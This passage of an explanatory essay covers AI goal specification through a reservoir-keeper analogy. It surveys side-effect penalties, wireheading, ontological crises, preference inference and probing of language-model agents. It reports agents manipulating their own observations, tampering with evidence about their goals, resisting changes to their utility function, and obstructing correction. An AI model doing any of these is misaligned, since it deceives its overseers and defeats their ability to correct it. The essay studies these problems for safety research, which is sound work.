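If the river had its own spring, the keeper could fill the town's tanks without taking anything from it. A partial goal would then give him no reason either to harm the river or to spare it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if a robot may waste resources, the best guarantee comes from switching it off at once, because it could destroy any amount of an unmentioned attribute for a tiny gain. They therefore study an *efficient* robot, which reduces the attributes its goal leaves out only to get more of those it includes. Such a robot would leave the spring alone. Attributes may even support each other. If the river feeds the town's wells, a keeper who cares only about the town will look after the river, though only as far as the wells need it.

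Stopping early can help too. In the table above, a keeper who stopped once the town had five units would have done as well as possible. Marklund and colleagues call their version of this *Goldilocks' Law*. Their agent weighs its goal against a penalty for departing from the best policies it could have chosen in ignorance. They prove that, however little information the designer can convey, some goal and some weight make the agent do better than it would in ignorance, provided that some of those policies can turn out better than others.

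The theorem doesn't tell the designer which weight to use. To stop the keeper at the right time, someone has to know when the river's losses start to outweigh the town's gains, and the keeper's goal doesn't record those losses. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a paper on training language models with automatic checks, describes a related limit. It points out that a penalty for departing from a reference policy restricts how far behaviour moves but not in which direction. From an even split, every move towards the town is a loss, and restraint only keeps that loss small, at 0.02 for the first unit.

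### Holding the rest still, or correcting the goal

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies and a combination of them. One is to stop the robot from changing any attribute that its goal doesn't mention, so that any rise in its score is a real gain. But when all ten units are in use, a keeper who may not touch the river's share can't give the town any more. This remedy also requires knowing which attributes the goal leaves out, and if they were known, they could perhaps have been included in the goal.

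The other remedy is to keep changing the goal. The person tells an efficient robot to count whichever attributes are currently most sensitive, lets it work briefly, and then checks the sensitivities again. When the town has one unit and the river has nine, the town's sensitivity is 0.5 and the river's is 0.17, so the keeper should count the town. When each has five units, the sensitivities are equal and he should stop.

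Combining the two reaches the best possible outcome. Suppose twelve units are split so that the town gets one, the river four and the farms seven, an allocation with a value of 5.65. The person names the town as the most sensitive attribute and the farms as the least, and the robot holds the river fixed. It then divides the other eight units evenly between the town and the farms, so all three have four and the value rises to 6, the maximum.

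This requires a person who can tell how sensitive each attribute is, and a robot that neither obstructs corrections nor changes the world faster than the person can react. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares the designer of a goal to someone drafting a contract, since neither can turn everything they intend into workable terms. An agent that acts for itself has no one else to correct it, so it must notice its own omissions.

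### Can a penalty protect what nobody listed?

From about 2018, researchers tried to protect unmentioned things without listing them, by penalising an agent for its effects on the world in general. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's reward as

task reward − β × deviation from a baseline

The weight β should be large enough that the agent walks round a vase instead of through it, but small enough that it still breaks eggs to make an omelette.

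If the baseline is the world as the agent found it, the agent resists changes it didn't cause. In one simulated world, a dish of sushi moves along a belt towards a hungry diner, and the agent takes it off the belt to stop the diner eating it. Another baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had never acted. With this baseline, an agent that earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt then puts it back, because the vase would have broken without the agent.

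Krakovna and colleagues instead use a stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that step. Comparing only the immediate results would miss the harm in placing a vase on the belt, because the vase is still whole a moment later. They therefore project both cases forward with no further action and compare the results. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still uses this baseline, partly because it makes the penalty for not acting zero. That can be a drawback, because the keeper who does nothing on a stormy night and lets the dam overflow also gets no penalty.

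The agent also needs a measure of deviation. If it asks only whether it could get back to the baseline, breaking one vase counts as much as breaking a hundred. *Relative reachability* asks how many states have become harder to reach:

deviation = average over all states s of max(reachability of s from the baseline − reachability of s from here, 0)

Suppose a bridge, a mill and an orchard stand below the dam, and the keeper can wash any of them away but can't restore them. Each is either standing or gone, so there are eight states, and at first he can reach them all. If he washes away the bridge, he can no longer reach four of the eight, a deviation of 0.5. Washing away all three leaves him one state, a deviation of 0.875. The measure counts all states equally, regardless of their value, so washing away a hospital in place of the bridge would also be a deviation of 0.5.

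*Attainable utility* replaces the states with a set of auxiliary goals and measures how much an action changes the agent's ability to achieve each one. An action that affects many unrelated goals is likely to affect the right one too. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports that, in small grid worlds, even randomly generated auxiliary goals made agents cautious but still effective. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) treats setting a goal as a repeated game between designer and agent. In this game, the penalty has the more modest purpose of keeping the agent's options open so that the designer can still correct the goal later.

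In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), Overman and Bayati list three limitations of the original method. The agent must work out the best it could do for every auxiliary goal, there is no principled way to choose the penalty's weight, and there is no guarantee about how often harm will occur. Their own version accepts any scores that overseers can supply and adjusts the weight after each observed result, so that the long-run rate of observed harm stays below a chosen target. In *RLVP* (2026), agents trained with a penalty and no reward for the task ended up never completing it.

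*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) raises the deeper objection that attainable utility and a related method protect the agent's own options. Suppose the keeper padlocks the farmers' intakes and keeps the key. He can still bring about everything he could before, after a moment's delay, so the penalty is close to zero, but the farmers have lost all control of their water. The paper instead proposes a limit on harm to the people affected, which takes priority over the agent's own objective.

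That limit, like the penalties, covers only what the agent's model includes. If the keeper's model leaves out the village downstream, flooding it doesn't make any state in the model harder to reach. A general penalty can protect things his goal leaves out, but only if they are in his model.

### What is a goal about?

The keeper wants water in the lake, but he sees only a mark on the wall. If his goal were a high reading, he could achieve it by repainting the wall. In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau argued that many kinds of agent would do the equivalent if they had a *delusion box*, a device that lets an agent choose its own observations.

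Hibbard (2011, *Model-based Utility Functions*) proposed that an agent should first learn a model of its environment, then calculate utility from the model's variables. He illustrated this with a world of three on-off variables. The agent observes two of them and scores a point whenever its action matches the third. The third always equals the value that one of the observed variables had a step earlier, so an agent that keeps watching always knows it. If the agent uses the delusion box for one step, it has to predict the variable it missed, and its prediction is wrong one time in a hundred. It therefore leaves the box alone. Repainting the wall would likewise make the keeper less sure how much water he has, without helping him store it.

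Hibbard gave examples, not a general proof, and noted that an agent in a fully predictable world could stop observing once its model was accurate. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) also concludes that an agent whose utility depends only on the inner state has no incentive to deceive itself. But it adds that an agent still learning its utility function may tamper with the evidence to make an easier goal look like the right one.

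Somebody writes the goal before the agent learns its model, so the goal has to start as a description, such as "John Smith is healthy", which the agent then matches to something in the model. Hibbard accepts that a description may match nothing, or several things, but expects human designers to write descriptions that work. He is less confident in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015). People can check a self-driving car's model because it covers a small part of what its passenger knows. But nobody could understand the model of a system that had learned how billions of people influence one another, so its designers couldn't check what their descriptions had matched.

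### When one goal variable becomes two

Suppose the keeper wants the town's water to be clean. In his model, water is either clean and looks clear, or dirty and looks brown. Then he learns about germs, and that some clear water is infected while some brown water is safe and only stained by peat. His old variable has split into two, clarity and safety, and his goal could refer to either.

de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an *ontological crisis*: an agent replaces its model, and its goal, stated in the old terms, may have no definite meaning in the new ones. His solution is to translate each new state into a probability distribution over old states, and give it the average of their utilities:

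new utility of s′ = Σ P(old state s | new state s′) × old utility of s

He chooses the probabilities so that the agent can translate a state from either model into the other, predict the result of an action there, and translate back with as little loss of accuracy as possible. Both models should also predict the same observations.

In his example, an agent believes that it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It then discovers that the corridor has five positions. His program matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, the new second position with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. It split the new middle position almost equally between the old second and third. The agent still wants to stand at the right-hand end, as one would hope. If it had wanted to stand in the old third position, it would now give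 the new fourth position a utility of 1 and the middle one a utility of about 0.5.

The corridor is an easy case because the agent can see when it is at the end, but the water is harder. If the keeper can observe only its colour, de Blanc's method translates all clear water as clean, even if it is infected, because any other translation predicts the colour less well. Filtering, which removes the stain, keeps its full value, while chlorine, which kills the germs, has none. The method preserves the old model's predictions but not the keeper's reason for wanting clean water. De Blanc offered it only as a start, calling it ad hoc and too slow for large models. It also assumes that the agent's senses and possible actions stay the same.

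### Whose variables count?

Suppose an engineer who knows about germs wants to help a keeper who doesn't. The keeper wants the water to be clean, not merely to believe that it is. But "clean" is a variable in his model that the engineer's model lacks. She will predict badly if she plans with his model, but to plan with her own, she has to decide what his goal means in it. Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* describes this difficulty in general terms. People's values depend on hidden variables in their own models, and somebody has to say which things in the world, if any, those variables correspond to.

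She can't settle it in the usual ways. If she shows him glasses of water, he will rank a clear, infected one above a brown, safe one. Wentworth gives a similar example, in which an AI shows people pictures of possible worlds and learns from their rankings to keep mass graves out of the news. If she describes what she could do and asks him to rank the actions, he will use his own model, in which chlorine does nothing. His past behaviour reflects only what he believed about the water, so it won't help either.

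Some hidden variables correspond to nothing in the world. Somebody may sincerely want ghosts to be happy, but a helper who knows there are no ghosts has no outcome to work towards. Other variables, such as "tree", correspond to a pattern that an observer with a very different model would also find, since examining one tree reveals a good deal about the next. When the keeper wants "clean" water, the word could mean clear or safe. Both are real patterns, so showing that the word refers to something real doesn't show which of them he wants.

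### Can't agents simply revise their goals?

People seem able to adapt their goals when their models of the world change. After they learned about germs, they still wanted clean water, but they mostly came to care more about whether it was safe than about its colour. Hibbard thinks people attach their motives to new parts of their models as they learn, and de Blanc suggests finding out how they do it.

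The keeper can easily revise his goal if he wanted clean water for a further reason, such as keeping people well. Illness appears in both models, so he can use it to choose safety. "Clean" was only a step towards another goal, and he can replace it as he would a faulty rule. But if he loved clean water for its own sake, his old goal would give him no way to choose, and he would have to make a new decision about what to value.

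The keeper also can't rely on his current goal to work out that it needs revising. Hibbard proves that, under some common assumptions, an agent that could change its utility function would choose not to. A keeper who has translated "clean" as "clear" will judge any proposed change by how clear it leaves the water, so he will reject one that takes money from filters to buy chlorine. Something else has to prompt the revision, such as another goal, a person who objects, or a procedure that he adopted before the crisis.

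A revised goal doesn't have to be perfect. *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, a later post, uses Goodhart's law to argue that an approximate account of somebody's values is almost never good enough to optimise, but the water example supports a milder conclusion. Suppose the keeper learns to count the river but gives it the wrong weight, so that he maximises √x + w√y.

| Weight on the river, w | Town | River | True value |
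|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 0.9 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 4.47 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

If he gives the river even half its proper weight, he avoids more than four fifths of the loss, so most of the benefit comes from counting it at all. This depends on the square roots being smooth. If all the fish died once the river fell below 4.6 units, a small error could be disastrous.

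How fast the agent acts also matters. If the keeper drains the river a little each year, people can complain while there are still fish in it, but if he drains it overnight, he may be unable to repair the damage even if he agrees with every complaint.

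## How can an observer find out what an agent's model contains?

People who want to correct the keeper need to know whether his goals or his model are at fault, and they may not be able to tell from his behaviour. Suppose he opens the gate on an evening when he can't see the rain, although opening it in heavy rain floods the village downstream. At least three kinds of keeper would do this. A callous keeper knows about the village but doesn't care about it. A gloomy keeper cares about the village but thinks the probability of heavy rain is 0.4, when it is really 0.3. An unaware keeper has never thought of the village, but would care about it if he had.

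| Keeper | His probability of heavy rain | Value he expects from opening | Value he expects from shutting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Callous | 0.3 | 4.6 | 1 |
| Gloomy | 0.4 | −1.2 | −2 |
| Unaware | 0.3 | 4.6 | 1 |

An observer can tell the three keepers apart by changing what they believe. If a forecast convinces all three that the probability is 0.25, the gloomy keeper shuts the gate, because he opens it only above 0.35. The other two still open it, because their threshold is 0.19. If the observer then mentions the village, the unaware keeper also shuts the gate, but the callous one still opens it.

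### Could he want the opposite?

These tests would not expose a keeper whose goals are the exact reverse of the callous keeper's and who always picks the option that serves his own goals worst. He most wants the dam to overflow, yet he does what the callous keeper does in every situation. Asking him what he wants won't help, because his answers are behaviour too, and he chooses them the same way he chooses gate settings.

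Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, put the problem in general terms. They describe an agent by a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns any reward function into a policy and so contains all the agent's rationality and biases. An observer who knows the agent's policy perfectly still knows only the result, p(R). Any reward function fits any policy, because the planner might ignore the reward altogether. And if −p is the planner that does with each reward function what p would do with its opposite, then

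(−p)(−R) = p(R)

More observation can't separate the two, because they agree everywhere.

Preferring simpler hypotheses does little to rule out the perverse keeper. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces a description of the planner and the reward. Reversing both adds only two minus signs to the program, so the reversed pair is about as simple as the original. Some absurd pairs are close to the simplest possible. For example, an observer could say that the keeper gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever he in fact does, and that he always takes the largest immediate reward. This requires little more than a description of his behaviour, and no pair that fits can be much shorter, because every such pair implies the same behaviour. These results hold for any programming language that can express such operations briefly.

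Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that an account most people would find reasonable is much more complicated than the absurd ones. It would have to specify, for example, how much an irrelevant number changes what somebody will pay for chocolate, and why it has less effect on what they will pay for wine. The case of the perverse keeper doesn't depend on this conjecture, because simplicity can't rule him out even if the competing accounts are only equally simple.

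They conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions*, about which goals are likely or what counts as roughly rational, and that observation alone can't supply them. People must already share many of these assumptions, because they often agree about what somebody else wants. One modest assumption is that the keeper usually tries to get what he wants, which rules out the perverse keeper. An observer who assumes only this still can't tell whether the keeper is callous, gloomy or unaware, and methods for distinguishing these cases have to assume more.

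### What can an observer infer if the goal is known?

*Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that when an observer knows an agent's utilities and that it maximises expected utility, the agent's switch from one option to another reveals what it believes about their effects. If the water board raises the penalty for opening the gate and the keeper stops opening it when the penalty reaches 3.6, an observer who assumes he leaves out the village can infer that he gives heavy rain a probability of 0.3. But if he counts the village, the same switch implies a probability of 0.56. The observer can therefore infer the keeper's belief from the switch only if the observer also knows which consequences he is weighing.

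*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves that even complete data on an agent's choices and their results may not be enough to determine its causal beliefs. The proof assumes that the agent knows exactly what its actions lead to under present conditions, and that the observer can see how well each action turns out. In the paper's example, a medical AI chooses between treatments A and B. Forty in every hundred patients have healthy blood pressure. Treatment B works for all forty, and treatment A works for twenty of them. Doctors now want to use the system for patients who also take a drug that gives everybody healthy blood pressure.

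The data determine the outcome only for the 40 patients who would have had healthy blood pressure anyway. For the other 60, the predicted outcome depends on the system's causal model, which the observer can't see. The system might believe that B will work for anywhere from 40 to 100 patients, and A for anywhere from 20 to 80. Because these ranges overlap, the observer can't rule out either choice. Bellot and colleagues construct two models that fit all the data equally well. In one, B works for 80 patients and A for 20. In the other, B works for 40 and A for 80.

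If 80 of every 100 patients already had healthy blood pressure, and B worked for all 80 but A for only 20 of them, the ranges would be 80 to 100 for B and 20 to 40 for A. The system would then certainly choose B. An agent is therefore easier to predict in new conditions if those conditions were already common before the change. If the observer knows that something about blood pressure will change, but not what, no amount of earlier data can rule out any choice.

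Bellot and colleagues also relax the assumption that the observer knows the goal. If the system could define success in any way, the observer can't use its past choices to rule out anything it might do in the new conditions. The observer can still draw a weaker conclusion if any treatment that works by the observer's measure is at least 90 per cent likely to count as a success by the system's. The system might then think B worse than A by at most 64 patients in a hundred, compared with at most 40 when the goal is known.

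### Changing how the world responds

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider. The paper doesn't assume that the observer already knows which variables are goals or instruments.

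To test for this, they add a *mechanism* node for every variable, which determines how that variable depends on the ones with arrows into it. The mechanism behind the gate's position is the keeper's policy, and the mechanism behind the lake's level is the true relation between level, rain and gate. Lifting the gate on a single night changes a variable, while rebuilding the wheel so that it always turns the gate the other way changes a mechanism, and the keeper has time to find out and adapt.

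In the smallest example, a mouse starts in the middle of a row of three squares and chooses to go left or right. Because the ground is icy, it moves in the chosen direction with probability 0.75 and in the opposite direction otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. Choosing right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and choosing left gets it with probability 0.3, so the mouse chooses right. An experimenter who knows none of this can record three variables: the mouse's choice, its position, and whether it gets the cheese.

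1. Change one mechanism at a time while holding the others still, apart from the one under observation. Draw an arrow from the changed mechanism to any that responds. If the cheese is now usually on the left, or the ice usually carries the mouse the wrong way, the mouse learns to go left. Its policy therefore responds to both the other mechanisms.
2. For each of these arrows, cut the variable whose mechanism changed off from everything it affects, and see whether the response remains. If getting the cheese no longer depends on the mouse's position, the mouse stops responding to changes in the ice. It still responds to changes in where the cheese is, because the cheese affects nothing further in the model.
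3. Cut the responding variable off from everything it affects, and see whether the response stops. If the mouse's choice no longer affects its position, it has no reason to respond to where the cheese is.
4. Call an arrow *terminal* if the response remains in step 2 and stops in step 3. The variable that responds is a decision, and the one it responds to is a utility. All other variables are chance events.
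5. Assign decisions and utilities to the same agent if terminal arrows connect them.

The experimenter ends up with an ordinary influence diagram in which the mouse's choice is a decision, the cheese is a utility and the position is a chance event. The diagram doesn't show whether the mouse wants the cheese or wants to avoid it, because a mouse that hated cheese would adapt just as readily. To find out, the experimenter has to see which way the mouse goes and assume that it is competent.

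A thermostat fails the test because it would keep switching the heater on in the cold even if somebody rewired the heater to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. The same applies to the float that kept the lake from overflowing, even though an observer could attribute consistent beliefs to it.

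The test can also expose a mistake in a diagram. *Agent Incentives* proposed a recommender system that maximises the clicks predicted by a model of a person's original opinions, so that it would have no incentive to change those opinions. Kenton and colleagues object that designers usually build such a model from records of past clicks. If people began to react differently to what the system showed them, the predicted clicks would change, and so would the system's policy. The system would therefore adapt to how it influences people, which the original diagram doesn't show.

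### What the experimenter must be able to do

Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure recovers the correct diagram, but only under strong conditions. The experimenter must be able to give every mechanism any form, and must measure each policy over, strictly speaking, infinitely many trials after the agent has finished learning. The agents must respond optimally to every change and never switch between equally good policies without a reason. No two agents can share a utility, because the procedure would merge them. For example, it would treat a robot that wants only what its owner wants as part of the same agent as the owner. Experimenters can come close to these conditions in a software simulation, but could hardly do so at a real reservoir.

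The labels also depend on which variables the experimenter includes. If the experimenter left out the cheese, the mouse's position would look like its utility. An experimenter who left out the town's water supply might conclude that the keeper wanted a full lake for its own sake.

The procedure alone also doesn't distinguish a callous keeper from an unaware one, because neither would respond if opening the gate no longer flooded the village. The proof requires the agent to know about every change, but an unaware keeper who learns about the village becomes aware of it. The experimenter would find out what he wants once he is informed, and could detect what he had overlooked only by comparing his choices before and after he learned about the village.

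### Inferring what a driver ignores

Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, try to infer what an agent has left out without telling it anything. They start from value-guided construal, in which an agent weighs how well a simplified model serves it against the number of things in it. They add a bias λ for each kind of object:

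P(construal C) ∝ exp( VOR(C) + Σ λᵢ × number of objects of kind i in C )

A negative λ means that the agent tends to ignore that kind of object even when it matters. The observer can't see the construal, so the probability of a route is an average over all the construals that might have produced it:

P(route | λ) = Σ P(route | C) × P(C | λ)

*Attention-aware inverse planning* means finding the biases that make the observed routes most likely.

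Suppose the keeper can't see the rain and always remembers that the dam can overflow. As calculated earlier, his construal scores −0.9 without the village and −1 with it. With no bias, he would think of the village on 48 per cent of evenings and open the gate on the rest. If he opens it on 90 per cent of evenings, the best estimate of his bias is −2.1. This estimate assumes that he cares about the village. A callous keeper would open the gate every evening, and an observer using the method would attribute this to an enormous bias against thinking of the village.

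Banerjee and colleagues first tested the method on a simple driving game. The driver earns 100 points for reaching the goal, and loses 100 for hitting a parked car and 10 for hitting a traffic cone. On ice, the car slips sideways with probability 0.4. A driver with a moderate bias against noticing ice drives over a harmless patch but avoids one near parked cars, while a driver with a strong bias drives over both. The researchers simulated 1,000 drivers with random biases about ice, cones and parked cars, and gave the method 125 routes from each. It recovered the biases about ice and cones well, but was less accurate for parked cars. The penalty for hitting a parked car is so large that drivers attend to parked cars almost regardless of their bias, so the bias has little effect on their routes.

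They also tried to explain an ice-ignoring driver's routes by *inverse reinforcement learning*, a method for inferring what an agent wants, usually by assuming that it understands its world. They allowed for an extra reward for driving on ice, another for ice between cones, and some random errors. The driver had crossed two patches about equally often, but the best-fitting policy mostly crossed only one of them and sometimes missed the goal. A simple liking for ice therefore doesn't explain the routes, but a more complex reward might. A separate reward for every move on every square, for example, would probably have come much closer.

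The larger test used ten traffic scenes recorded by the self-driving car company Waymo, in which a simulated driver had to merge, change lanes or give way. Other vehicles moved as they had in the recordings. The biases concerned where another vehicle was, which way it was heading and whether it was approaching. The method used 80 nine-second drives, or 12 minutes of driving, for each of 215 simulated drivers. Banerjee and colleagues report that it reliably recovered the biases. In a separate check using 1.5 to 75 minutes of driving, the error levelled off at about 12 minutes.

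In both tests, the simulated drivers followed the same model that the method used to interpret them, so the results show that the biases can be recovered if the model is right. Real drivers may not fit it. In the model, a driver keeps the same construal for the whole drive, and in the Waymo scenes each construal contained only one other vehicle. The observer also has to know the driver's rewards and list the possible biases in advance. As next steps, Banerjee and colleagues propose testing the method on human behaviour and inferring rewards and biases together.

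### Looking inside the agent

An observer can examine an artificial agent's internal workings as well as its behaviour. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) did both with GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI. They gave it a map of a grid and asked it to reach a goal square, one move at a time. They then trained a *probe*, a small network, to infer from the model's internal activity what the model takes each square to contain. The probe identified about 70 per cent of squares correctly. It usually placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions, but identified walls less accurately.

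The researchers used this decoded map to test whether the model's bad moves came from an inaccurate picture of the grid. Of the moves that were wrong on the true map, 57.9 per cent on average were right on the decoded one. This suggests that many failures came from a poor map rather than a weak commitment to the goal. However, the researchers trained the probe to reproduce the true grid, so errors in the decoded map may come from the probe rather than the model. Some moves will also look right by chance, especially on open grids, where two directions are often equally good. In mazes with a single route to the goal, the share was only 37.4 per cent.

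An agent may also perform poorly because it lacks ability. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore uses subtasks to estimate what a language model can do, then measures how fully it uses those abilities in the full task. Most of the models tested did not fully use their abilities.

Another test by Arghal and colleagues leaves the same ambiguity as the keeper case. They put a key in a grid with no door, so the key was useless. The model picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. It may have been pursuing keys as a goal, or acting on a rule from its training that keys help it make progress. The researchers suspect an association learned in training, but picking up the key fits both explanations.

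Information that a probe can read doesn't necessarily guide what the agent does. When Arghal and colleagues altered the internal activity in a single layer, at the points where the probe had read the map, the model's choices didn't change. The choices changed only when the researchers altered all the layers at once, either at the description of the grid or just before the model's answer.
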